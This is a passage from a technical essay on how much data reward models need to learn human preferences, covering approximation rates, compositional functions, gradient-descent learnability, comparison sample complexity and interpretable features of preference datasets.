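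The inputs may also occupy only a thin part of the space. Sensible English answers are a tiny fraction of all possible strings, and their embeddings may lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, 2025) proves that the dimension of the surface then replaces $d$ in Stone's rate. For a ten-dimensional surface and two derivatives, the rate gives 10 million examples, however many coordinates the embedding has, though the omitted constant depends on the surface's shape. Tang considers this assumption easier to check in practice than assumptions about how the function is composed. Danhofer and colleagues are more doubtful, because real data surfaces are less regular than textbook ones and it is not known whether a learner can efficiently find the map onto them.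 The guarantee also covers only inputs from the same surface as the training data, and an optimized policy may well produce responses off that surface.

In a multi-index model, the inputs can fill the whole space, but the function depends on only $k$ directions. The exponent becomes $2 + k/\beta$, so a function with ten directions and two derivatives again needs 10 million examples, plus those needed to find the directions. A network needs only one hidden layer to exploit this structure.

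Some functions that no projection can simplify can still be computed in simple steps. A reward that depended only on the input's distance from the origin would have full effective dimension, because every coordinate affects that distance. But a network could learn to compute the squared distance, which is a very smooth function, and then learn how the reward varies with that one number. Jacot and colleagues give this as an example of learning a symmetry, since rotating the input doesn't change the reward.

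### Functions composed of small parts

Compositional sparsity extends this idea to many steps. The tree below combines eight inputs through seven functions, $h_1$ to $h_7$, each taking only two numbers.

```
x1   x2   x3   x4   x5   x6   x7   x8
  \ /       \ /       \ /       \ /
   h1        h2        h3        h4
     \     /             \     /
        h5                  h6
           \              /
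                  h7
```

Poggio and colleagues proved that if each part changes gradually, a deep network with the same structure as the tree can approximate the whole function with on the order of $(d-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2}$ units. For eight inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 700 units, compared with $\varepsilon^{-d}$, or 100 million, for the shallow network. For a thousand inputs, it is about 100,000, compared with $10^{1000}$.

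To see the reason for the difference, suppose the function is stored in lookup tables, and each input and intermediate result can take ten values. The table for $h_1$ then has 100 entries, and the seven tables for the whole tree have 700. A single table from all eight inputs to the output would have 100 million. A deep network can store the small tables and pass results from one to the next, but a network with one hidden layer can't feed intermediate results into further tables.

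Errors also pass from one part to the next. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) bounds how they accumulate. If no part magnifies differences between its inputs, the final error is at most three times that of a single part, because the tree has three levels. Each part then has to be accurate to 0.033 for the output to be accurate to 0.1, which raises the count from 700 units to 6,300. If every part could magnify differences tenfold, the final error could be 111 times that of a single part. Small parts therefore help much less when a slight change in their input can change their output sharply, as in a rule with a sharp cutoff.

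Some functions with small parts don't need depth. The toy reward introduced earlier, $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + \dots$, is a sum, so a single hidden layer can use a separate group of units for each product. Depth helps when the result of one step feeds into another, as in the product of all eight inputs. Poggio notes that the size of a flat network for this product grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A reward that adds up independent merits resembles the sum. But if a correct fact counts only when it answers the question, and the question itself depends on what the user meant, the reward is nested.

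The network can have extra connections as long as it contains the tree. A fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from all units in the previous layer, contains many trees, but training may not find the right one. When Poggio and colleagues trained networks to classify small photographs, five-layer networks whose units each received input from only a small patch of the layer below did much better than a five-layer fully connected network, even when the patches shared no weights. The fully connected network could also have represented local connections, but training did not find an equally good solution.

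### How much data small parts save

Tang shows that fully connected networks can reach Stone's rate, up to logarithmic factors. Farrell and colleagues had earlier guaranteed only a slower rate, because their proof used a much wider network than necessary. For eight inputs, two derivatives and an error of 0.1, the older guarantee requires 10 billion examples and Tang's a million. The same method covers compositional functions, with $d$ replaced by the number of inputs to the largest part. A function composed of two-input parts therefore has the same exponent as a function of two inputs, even if the whole function takes a thousand inputs.

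| Assumption about the function or data | Examples for a typical error of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 8 inputs, 2 derivatives | $10^6$ |
| 1,000 inputs, 2 derivatives | $10^{502}$ |
| 1,000 inputs, 500 derivatives | $10^4$ |
| 1,000 inputs, data on a 10-dimensional surface, 2 derivatives | $10^7$ |
| 1,000 inputs, 10 relevant directions, 2 derivatives | $10^7$ |
| 1,000 inputs, parts with 2 inputs each, 2 derivatives | $10^3$ |

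The last row looks almost too good, partly because it omits the constant. That constant depends on the number of parts, which is at least several hundred for a function that uses a thousand inputs.

A single difficult part can also greatly increase the number of examples needed. Jacot and colleagues derive a rate in which each part has its own ratio of inputs to derivatives and only the largest ratio matters. If a reward consisted of a hundred simple judgments and one that weighed fifty considerations jointly, the exponent would be that of the fifty-input judgment. In one of their experiments, a smooth function with eight derivatives reduced 15 inputs to 3 numbers, and a rougher function with two derivatives mapped these to the output. The ratios are 1.9 and 1.5, so reaching an error of 0.1 should take about 7,500 examples. A learner that treated the whole as one rough function of 15 inputs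 would have a ratio of 7.5 and need about 3 billion examples.

The experiments supported the general pattern, with error on compositional tasks like this one falling faster with more data for deep networks than for shallow ones. The rates at which error fell roughly matched the theory, but the theoretical bound on the error itself was about 10 million times too large.

Results that count weights, such as Tang's, require the network to have fewer weights than there are training examples. Reward models don't meet this requirement, since they have billions of weights and are trained on far fewer comparisons. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, avoid the requirement by limiting the size of the weights instead of their number. They take the square root of the sum of squared weights in each layer and cap the product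 of these values across layers. The network can then be any width, and the rate still depends on the number of inputs to each part of the function instead of the number of inputs to the whole.

The resulting guarantee is weak. For the eight-input tree with two derivatives, the bound on squared error shrinks like $n^{-1/14}$, so a typical error of 0.1 takes $10^{28}$ examples. Under Stone's rate, which assumes no such structure, the same accuracy takes a million. The new bound is better only in high dimensions. With 1,024 inputs, it requires $10^{84}$ examples for a tree, while Stone's rate requires $10^{514}$ for an unstructured function. Huang and colleagues say that their bound is slower than the classical benchmark and that nobody knows whether it can be improved. The bound is evidence that very large networks can benefit when a function is built from small parts, but it cannot explain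 why they learn from realistic amounts of data.

All these guarantees also assume that training finds the best-fitting network, or one close to it. Jacot and colleagues point out that finding such a network is NP-hard for their kind of penalty, even with a single hidden layer, so no efficient method can succeed in every case unless P equals NP.

### If a brain can compute it, can a network learn it?

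The proof that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse starts from a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. Each step depends only on the symbol being read and the machine's internal state. Writing out the steps in order gives a circuit in which every gate has at most three inputs, and a small group of artificial neurons can compute each gate's output. If the number of steps grows only polynomially with the length of the input, so do the sizes of the circuit and the network.

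This suggests a quick argument that preferences must be learnable. A labeler's brain compares two responses within minutes, so the comparison is efficiently computable. It is therefore compositionally sparse, and deep networks avoid the curse of dimensionality on such functions.

The argument shows that a network of manageable size could represent the labeler's preferences, but not that it could learn them from examples. The pseudorandom functions that Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali constructed in 1986 are easy to compute but hard to learn. Anyone with the secret key can compute such a function quickly, but without the key no efficient procedure can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses. An efficient learner that predicted new outputs noticeably better than chance could make that distinction, so no such learner exists. The construction assumes, as does much of modern cryptography, that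 some functions are one-way, meaning easy to compute and hard to invert. Danhofer and colleagues conclude that learning arbitrary compositionally sparse functions from examples is infeasible in the worst case, whatever form the learner's predictions take.

The function is hard to learn because the learner has no practical way to find the key. If the key has 128 bits, the function has a short description for anyone who knows the construction, and identifying the key takes little data. Each yes-or-no example rules out about half of the remaining keys, so 150 examples would almost certainly leave only the right one among the $2^{128}$ candidates.

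Human preferences are surely not pseudorandom, since people predict each other's reactions all the time. But the theorem doesn't establish this, and people's success is weaker evidence about networks than it seems. Someone who predicts a stranger's reaction to a scorpion has a brain much like the stranger's and may simply be consulting their own, just as someone who has the key to a pseudorandom function can compute its outputs.

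The theorem doesn't support Poggio's further conclusion that efficient computability also leads to efficient optimization, through a hierarchical search over the parts. Pseudorandom functions rule out such efficient optimization in general when the learner sees only inputs and outputs. In a position paper, Danhofer and colleagues, including Poggio, accept this limit and describe a way around it. Any efficiently computable function becomes learnable if the learner receives examples for each of its small parts, because each part is easy to learn on its own.

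A comparison gives only the final verdict. Ordinary text often includes the steps behind it too, as when a reviewer explains that an answer was accurate but missed the point of the question. Danhofer and colleagues suggest that such intermediate results help explain how language models learn to reason. If the same is true of evaluation, models may learn the parts of human preferences in pretraining and learn how to combine them from comparisons. This depends on whether people write down enough of the relevant steps, which is an empirical question.

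Some older arguments that learning is hard relied on a different assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the worst-case time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI announced a refutation in October 2026, and *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) reports that the hypothesis is wrong. Lower bounds that depended on it have therefore lost their support. The practical effect is small for now. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider) calculates that the new algorithm does no better than exhaustive search on any input that would fit in a computer's memory. The argument from pseudorandom functions still holds, because the algorithm is faster than exponential but not polynomial, and so does not show that every one-way function is easy to invert.

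### What gradient descent can find

Gradient descent, which improves a network by many small adjustments, may fail to learn a function that another method can learn efficiently. The standard example is parity. Suppose each of 1,000 inputs is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and the output is the product of four of them, $z_1z_2z_3z_4$. The learner doesn't know which four. This function depends on only four inputs, has small parts and can be described briefly, so it is structured in every sense discussed so far. There are about 41 billion ways to choose the four inputs, but about 50 error-free examples would almost certainly be enough to identify the right choice. With a thousand or so examples, a computer can find it quickly by solving a system of linear equations.

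Gradient descent struggles much more because it relies on correlations. Knowing up to three of the four relevant inputs does not help predict their product, because the remaining inputs are equally likely to flip its sign or leave it unchanged. A network that starts with random weights therefore gets almost no indication of which inputs to use. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, calculate that with $d$ inputs the useful signal is on the order of $d^{-3/2}$, or about 0.00003 for 1,000 inputs. Finding the four relevant inputs then takes on the order of $d^3$ steps, or about a billion, with a new example at each step.

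They compare this with a staircase function of the same four inputs:

$$z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4$$

The first term correlates with $z_1$ alone, so the network soon learns to use $z_1$. The second term is then easy to detect because only $z_2$ is missing, and the network learns the remaining terms one by one in the same way. Learning the whole function takes on the order of $d$ steps, or about a thousand, even though its last term is the difficult product.

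Abbe and colleagues measure this difference by a function's leap. They write the function as a sum of products and arrange the products in the most favorable order. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any product adds to those in the products before it. It is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the lone product. They conjecture that gradient descent needs on the order of $d^{\,\text{leap}-1}$ steps, and never fewer than about $d$. Adding the single term $z_1z_2$ to the four-way product therefore lowers the leap to 2 and the number of steps from a billion to roughly a thousand.

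In one simulation, a network with 100 inputs was trained on a sum of four products. The products contained 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs, each including all the inputs of the one before. The error stayed flat for long periods and dropped suddenly each time the network learned the next product. Someone who stopped training during a flat period could easily have concluded that there was nothing more to learn.

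A function that depends on only one direction of its input can also be slow to learn. For normally distributed inputs, learning time depends on the information exponent, the degree of the lowest non-constant term when the function is written in Hermite polynomials. The first three non-constant ones are $z$, $z^2-1$ and $z^3-3z$, which are uncorrelated with one another. The function $z^3$ equals $(z^3-3z) + 3z$, so it includes the first polynomial. Its information exponent is therefore 1, and it takes about a thousand steps to learn in 1,000 dimensions. Subtracting $3z$ leaves only the third polynomial, which raises the exponent to 3 and the learning time to about a million steps, although both functions have an effective dimension of 1.

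Gradient descent still has an important advantage over kernel methods, which in effect fit a weighted sum of features fixed in advance. Abbe and colleagues cite proofs that a kernel method needs on the order of $d^4$ examples or features for the staircase, as it does for the lone product, because it cannot use the lower steps to find the higher ones. If only the last linear layer of a reward model is trained, its features are also fixed, so it depends entirely on pretraining having produced the right ones. Training the whole network may allow it to learn others.

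This theory's limits matter if we apply it to preferences. Abbe and colleagues proved their conjecture only for certain functions of normally distributed inputs and for two-layer networks with a modified training procedure. They also assume that each example appears only once in training. According to research that Danhofer and colleagues cite, reusing examples can completely change how many examples a network needs.

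The assumption of independent, balanced inputs is the least realistic one for text. If each of the four inputs in the parity example were $+1$ in 90% of cases instead of 50%, the product would correlate at about 0.34 with each of them, giving the network a clear signal to learn from. The features of real responses are both unbalanced and related to one another, so pure parities should be rare.

Preferences are probably more like staircases. Accuracy is usually good by itself and matters more when the stakes are high, so a network can learn the simple effect first and then the interaction. In some interactions, neither feature may have an effect by itself. People might like a joke in a wedding speech and dislike it in a eulogy, so joking would have no average effect in a balanced set of examples. This is a leap of 2, which a network can still learn from relatively few labels. Judgments would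 be much harder to learn if they depended on three or four features jointly and no smaller combination of those features had an average effect. For these, a network would need either a vast number of labels or text in which someone explains the reason.

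## How many comparisons does a reward model need?

The rates in the last section are for learners that receive noisy values of a function. A reward model receives only verdicts on pairs of responses, and its scores are useful only if a policy that relies on them chooses good responses. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee for this case. It measures success by regret, which is the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the response with the highest learned reward, averaged over all prompts.

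### What smoothness alone guarantees

Even the best network of a given size may not match the true reward exactly, which causes approximation error. Training may also miss that best network, because a finite set of comparisons is never perfectly representative, and this causes stochastic error. A larger network reduces approximation error but increases stochastic error. Luo and colleagues saw this trade-off in simulations with ten inputs and 16,384 comparisons, using networks 4 to 4,096 units wide and 3 to 13 layers deep. Regret fell and then rose as the networks grew, though a broad range of sizes did almost equally well.

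They prove that, when the network size balances the two errors, the squared error of the learned reward shrinks at least as fast as $N^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, and $d$ and $\beta$ are again the numbers of inputs and bounded derivatives. For ten inputs and two derivatives the exponent is 1/7, so halving this bound takes $2^7$, or 128, times as many comparisons. Stone's exponent for noisy values is twice as large and would require only about 11 times as many, so a sharper proof might lower the factor of 128.

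How quickly regret falls also depends on how clear people's preferences are. The margin of a comparison is the distance between one half and the probability that people prefer the better response. Luo and colleagues limit the share of prompts on which the best response barely beats a given rival. For every $t$ between 0 and 1/2, they assume

$$\Pr\left(P(\text{best} \succ \text{rival}) - \tfrac12 \le t\right) \le c\, t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$$

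where the outer probability is over prompts and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c = 1$ and $t = 0.1$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the best response wins less than 60% of the time on at most 10% of prompts. With $\alpha = 0.75$, this happens on at most 0.1% of prompts. The condition has no force at $\alpha = 0$, and close calls disappear as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

Clear preferences help because the policy only has to find the best response. If that response is far ahead of its rivals, moderate errors in the scores leave it on top. Under the margin condition, regret shrinks at least as fast as

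$$N^{-\frac{\beta}{(d+2\beta)(3-2\alpha)}}$$

With $\alpha$ near 1, the bound on regret falls as fast as the squared error. With $\alpha = 0$, it falls only as fast as the cube root of the squared error, so halving the bound takes $128^3$, or about two million, times as many comparisons.

| Inputs (two derivatives) | Extra data to halve the bound, $\alpha$ near 1 | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0$ |
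|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 times | 64 times | 512 times |
| 10 | 128 times | 16,384 times | 2.1 million times |
| 4,096 | $2^{2050}$ times | $2^{4100}$ times | $2^{6150}$ times |

The last row has as many inputs as the embedding of a mid-sized language model, and no dataset could grow by such factors. Even with Stone's exponent, the factor would be $2^{1025}$ in the most favorable case. Yet developers get useful reward models from modest amounts of data, which suggests that real preferences have more structure than smoothness alone. This isn't proof, because the result is an upper bound that must cover the most difficult smooth rewards, and it may be loose even for those. For ten inputs, the theorem requires a network more than a million units wide, while some of the paper's experiments used four layers of 64 units. The reward in those experiments was also easier to learn than the hardest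 ones the theorem covers, since it depended on a single weighted sum of simple functions of the inputs.

The theorem also assumes a fixed list of possible responses, with enough comparisons to link them all, which is unrealistic for a language model.

To test the effect of unclear preferences, Luo and colleagues replaced the preference probabilities in 10% to 80% of the comparisons with random values between 40% and 60%. As the share of ambiguous comparisons grew, regret rose and varied more between runs. Luo and colleagues suggest that developers may need to filter out such comparisons. This is fairly safe under the Bradley–Terry model, because a near tie means that the two rewards are almost equal, so ranking them wrongly does little harm. But labelers may also split evenly because they can't tell which of two answers to a legal question is correct. A considered judgment might then strongly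 favor one answer, and filtering would remove the cases where the reward model most needs better labels.

### A linear reward on a pretrained embedding

The outlook is much better if the reward is a weighted sum of features that the learner already has. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that $r(x,y) = \theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed embedding from a pretrained model and only the weights $\theta$ are unknown. They show that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the typical error in the predicted reward differences on the training pairs is at most a constant times

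$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Halving this error takes four times as much data, whether the embedding has 10 coordinates or 4,096. Ignoring the constant and the logarithm, an error of 0.1 takes 1,000 comparisons for 10 coordinates and about 410,000 for 4,096.

The constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. If one response is better by 6 points, people choose it 99.8% of the time, and if it is better by 8 points, 99.97%. A few hundred labels would look much the same in both cases, so when preferences are very clear, it is easy to learn which response is better but hard to learn by how much.

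After pretraining, we can therefore ask whether preferences are simple in the embedding, and ideally close to linear, rather than whether they are a simple function of the text. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, provide some evidence. They froze the embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have 4,096 coordinates, and trained only a linear layer on 10,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. On new pairs from the same dataset, the model ranked the better response higher 82% of the time.

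With these numbers, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.64, so the theory guarantees little accuracy. The good result may mean that the relevant preferences vary along far fewer than 4,096 directions, although ranking a pair correctly requires only the right sign for the difference in reward. However, the test labels came from another reward model, which was built on Llama-3.1-8B, so the 82% measures agreement with a related network instead of with people. The Instruct version of Llama had also already been trained on human preferences, which may have made them unusually easy to predict from its embedding.

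Most developers train the whole network, so $\phi$ changes too. When Zhu and colleagues extend their analysis to rewards that are nonlinear in the weights, their error bound includes a term that no amount of data removes. They leave open whether a better analysis could eliminate it.

### Why a good fit can still give a bad policy

These error rates are all averages over pairs like those in the data, but a policy may choose responses that differ in ways the comparisons hardly tested. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four responses, in which the true reward is −1 times one feature plus 0.1 times another.

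| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

All but one of the $n$ comparisons are between A and B, and the other is between B and C. Because people's choices are noisy, B has a 27% chance of winning its comparison with C. When it does, the fitted model gives feature 1 a positive weight, and the policy picks A or B instead of D, losing at least one point. More comparisons between A and B don't help, because they contain no information about feature 1. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 however large $n$ is. A test on held-out comparisons would be unlikely to reveal the problem, since nearly all of them would also be between A and B.

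The data do contain enough information to choose well. D appears in no comparison, but it differs from C in the same way as A differs from B, so the many comparisons between A and B show that D is better than C. A pessimistic learner can use this information. It calculates the lowest reward each policy could earn under any weights reasonably consistent with the data, then chooses the policy for which that reward is highest. A and B then score badly because the value of feature 1 is estimated from a single comparison. The loss of the pessimistic policy shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

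In general, Zhu and colleagues bound the pessimistic policy's loss by $\sqrt{d/n}$ times a factor for coverage, meaning how well the comparisons test the features of the responses that the best policy would give. They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Computing the pessimistic policy is impractical for a large neural network, but they point out that the usual KL penalty has a similar purpose, since it keeps the policy near its starting point and so near responses that the data cover. The penalty is a crude substitute, because even a small change to the policy can be in a direction that the comparisons never tested.

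### Does a human-like representation help?

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether models learn values better when their embeddings match people's judgments of which things are similar. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a storekeeper. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were, and another 200 each rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten qualities, including morality, fairness, honesty and loyalty. The researchers averaged 20 ratings for each action and quality.

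They then obtained similarity scores for the same pairs from 20 language models. The correlation with people's scores ranged from 0.06 for the weakest models to 0.40 for GPT-4. For each model, a simple learning program used the model's fixed similarity scores to predict ratings. It trained on 25 of the actions for 1,000 rounds, choosing one action per round and receiving its rating with a little noise added. It then chose among the other 25 actions without further feedback.

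Programs with more human-like similarity scores generally chose better new actions. For morality, the correlation between human-likeness and the average rating of the chosen actions was 0.63. It rose to 0.77 when Wynn and colleagues measured human-likeness only on pairs of one practiced and one new action, which are the similarities used to extend judgments from practiced actions to new ones. On this measure, the correlations for nine of the ten qualities were between 0.50 and 0.77. For the tenth, how difficult an action is, the correlation was −0.06. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual.

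Twenty models are a small sample, and those with human-like similarity scores may also have been better in other ways. A further experiment partly addresses this. When the researchers gradually blended each model's similarity scores with the human ones, performance improved for every model. When the program used similarity scores based only on description length, the new actions it chose had an average morality rating of 52, compared with 71 when it used human scores. When the goal was instead to choose long descriptions, the length-based scores did better during practice but slightly worse on new actions (44 versus 48), apparently because the result depended heavily on how the actions were divided.

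This is good evidence that a suitable representation lets a learner generalize from a few dozen judgments. But the judgments were numerical ratings of one quality at a time, averaged over American internet users, and the actions were simple. Comparing two long answers to a medical question involves many qualities at once.

### How the number of values matters

*Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2025) examines how much data direct preference optimization (DPO) needs as the number of values grows. DPO trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Instead, the policy has an implicit reward, which is higher for responses that training has made more probable.

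In their theory, each of $K$ values has two clusters of prompts, one of statements that express the value and one of statements that oppose it. The model has to learn to agree with the former and disagree with the latter. If each cluster supplies $Q$ examples, the share of new examples that the model gets wrong is at most

$$2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}$$

Keeping this below 5% takes about 880 examples per cluster for 10 values, 995 for 100 and 1,110 for 1,000. The number per cluster grows only with the logarithm of the number of values, so the total grows slightly faster than the number of values, from about 18,000 examples for 10 values to 2.2 million for 1,000.

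The assumptions make the task easier than it sounds. The values correspond to perpendicular directions in the embedding, every response is a single token, and new prompts come from the same clusters as the training data. The clusters are also tight: an example's distance from its cluster's center is typically at most 7% of the distance from that center to the midpoint of the pair. A learner that copied the answer for the nearest known example would need about one example per cluster, so the 880 reflects the method of proof more than the difficulty of the task. The formula also holds only with a certain probability, and the stated lower bound on that probability is negative unless each cluster has more than about 160,000 examples.

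Im and Li checked parts of the theory on real models, using statements that express different personality traits and views. In Llama-3.1-8B, the embeddings of statements about different traits were nearly perpendicular once they subtracted what all the statements had in common. When they trained on 1 to 16 traits for the same number of steps, learning was slower with more traits. Test error rose almost linearly with the number of traits in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. This supports the claim that diversity makes learning harder, but it doesn't test the logarithmic law directly. Each statement also concerned only one trait, whereas labelers often have to weigh one value against another, as when the more honest of two answers is less kind.

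### Which comparisons to collect

The number of comparisons a reward model needs also depends on which pairs people judge. Pukdee and colleagues combine margin and coverage in one bound. Here a pair's margin is the difference between the true rewards of its two responses, and a model ranks the pair correctly if its error is smaller than the margin. The error depends on connectivity, which compares how much two reward functions disagree on the training pairs with how much they disagree on the test responses. Connectivity is the smallest ratio of the first to the second for any two reward functions the network could represent. If it is zero, two reward functions can agree on every training comparison and still disagree at test time, and more comparisons of the same kind won't show which is right. In the example with four responses, connectivity shrinks as the data grow, because only one of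 the $n$ comparisons tests feature 1.

Besides UltraFeedback, Pukdee and colleagues trained linear layers on 10,000 comparisons from each of three other datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback pairs.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

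HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasize safety, so they poorly cover the test's general instructions. SHP does better, with smaller margins but much higher connectivity. The pattern fits the theory, but four datasets can't establish it. PKU-SafeRLHF also slightly outperforms HH-RLHF despite lower connectivity and a slightly smaller margin.

More data also can't correct a mismatch between people's choices and the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues show that training then converges to the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the choices followed the model and by 6.6 points when they did not.

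Developers can change the margins by changing how they choose the pairs. A common method is to draw $N$ responses to a prompt, have a judge choose the best, and pair it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a larger $N$ widens the margins but lowers connectivity, because fewer pairs then compare two mediocre responses. In a test with UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, however, $N = 2$ gave accuracy up to 10 percentage points higher than $N = 8$.

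They recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce, but they count only $\log_2 N$ pairwise comparisons for finding the best of $N$ responses. That is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. A tournament among 16 responses takes 15 comparisons, so 2,048 pairs would require about 31,000 human judgments instead of 8,192. The method saves labor only if people can pick out the best response at a glance, as they may be able to with images.

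The choice of $N$ also affects the size of the learned rewards. Pukdee and colleagues analyze an idealized case in which the judge never makes a mistake and the rejected response is an independent draw. The learned reward then ranks responses correctly, but the gap between a response at the 90th percentile and a median one is about 0.6 with $N = 2$ and 8.8 with $N = 16$. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and their strength doesn't affect either gap. Since policy optimization multiplies the probability of a response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is again the weight of the KL penalty, the same penalty would restrain the policy far less with the $N = 16$ reward model than with the $N = 2$ one.

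## How few features explain which AI answers people choose?

A linear layer on a frozen embedding of 4,096 numbers can predict many preferences, which suggests that far fewer than 4,096 directions matter. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) tried to find those directions and describe them in words. They analyzed seven public datasets of comparisons. In LMArena, website visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. PRISM and Community Alignment come from people who talked with language models about values, and a Reddit dataset treats the more upvoted of two comments as the preferred response. The others are HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture.

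### Finding features and naming them

Movva and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model to turn each response into 1,536 numbers, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each difference from a few items in a learned dictionary:

$$e_A - e_B \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_{32} d_{32}$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction in the embedding space, and all pairs in a dataset share the same 32 directions. The weights $z_j$ vary from pair to pair, and on average only four are nonzero. If one direction corresponds to emojis, its weight is positive when A uses more of them, negative when B does, and zero when the two don't differ. This step doesn't use people's choices.

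GPT-5 named each feature by describing what distinguished the responses in five pairs where that feature had a large weight. A smaller model then applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the feature passed only if the model's labels correlated with the weights. Of the 224 features in the seven datasets, 160 passed.

They analyzed people's choices only after this step. For each feature, they used a logistic regression to estimate how it changes the chance that people prefer a response, with the difference in word count held constant. Of the 160 features, 98 had a statistically significant effect. The table gives examples in percentage points. Each figure compares pairs in which response A has more of the feature with pairs in which response B does.

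| Dataset | Feature | Change in A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | makes concrete, practical suggestions | +36 |
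| Community Alignment | emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The features partly match the reasons people give. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and 60% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

Some preferences reverse between datasets. LMArena voters mostly choose the answer that complies, even when the request is toxic, while HH-RLHF annotators prefer a refusal when the request is violent or illegal. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. A reward model trained on a mixture of these datasets therefore has to learn which preference applies in each context, or else average them. A short list of features does not capture this dependence on context.

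A single feature can still have a large effect on what a reward model learns. When Movva and colleagues trained one on LMArena comparisons, it chose the right response on only 8.9% of the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 test, where guessing gives 25%. They then reversed the labels of the 1,000 comparisons with the strongest refusal feature and trained again. Accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere.

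### How much the features predict

Movva and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well the features together predict choices. This is the chance that a randomly chosen pair in which A won gets a higher predicted probability that A wins than a randomly chosen pair in which B won. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. They compared the 32 features with the full embedding and with a reward model they fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B.

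| Dataset | 32 features | Full embedding | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

The paper's headline figure of 67% is the average of the five shares in the last column. Dividing the average gains instead (0.172 by 0.266) gives 65%. The paper also reports 84%, which is the average of the features' five shares of the full embedding's gain.

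Most of the shortfall comes from replacing the reward model with the frozen embedding, which accounts for 0.063 on average. Compressing the embedding's 1,536 numbers into 32 features accounts for another 0.030. With 128 features instead of 32, the autoencoder found 72 distinct differences between responses in Community Alignment, up from 24, but it predicted choices no better across the seven datasets. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, a workshop abstract about the same approach, reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of what embeddings can predict in six datasets.

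This is good evidence that a few nameable features drive a large part of people's choices in casual conversations. But the finding may not generalize, since on HH-RLHF the reward model captured more than three times as much signal as the features did.

### Principal components of a reward

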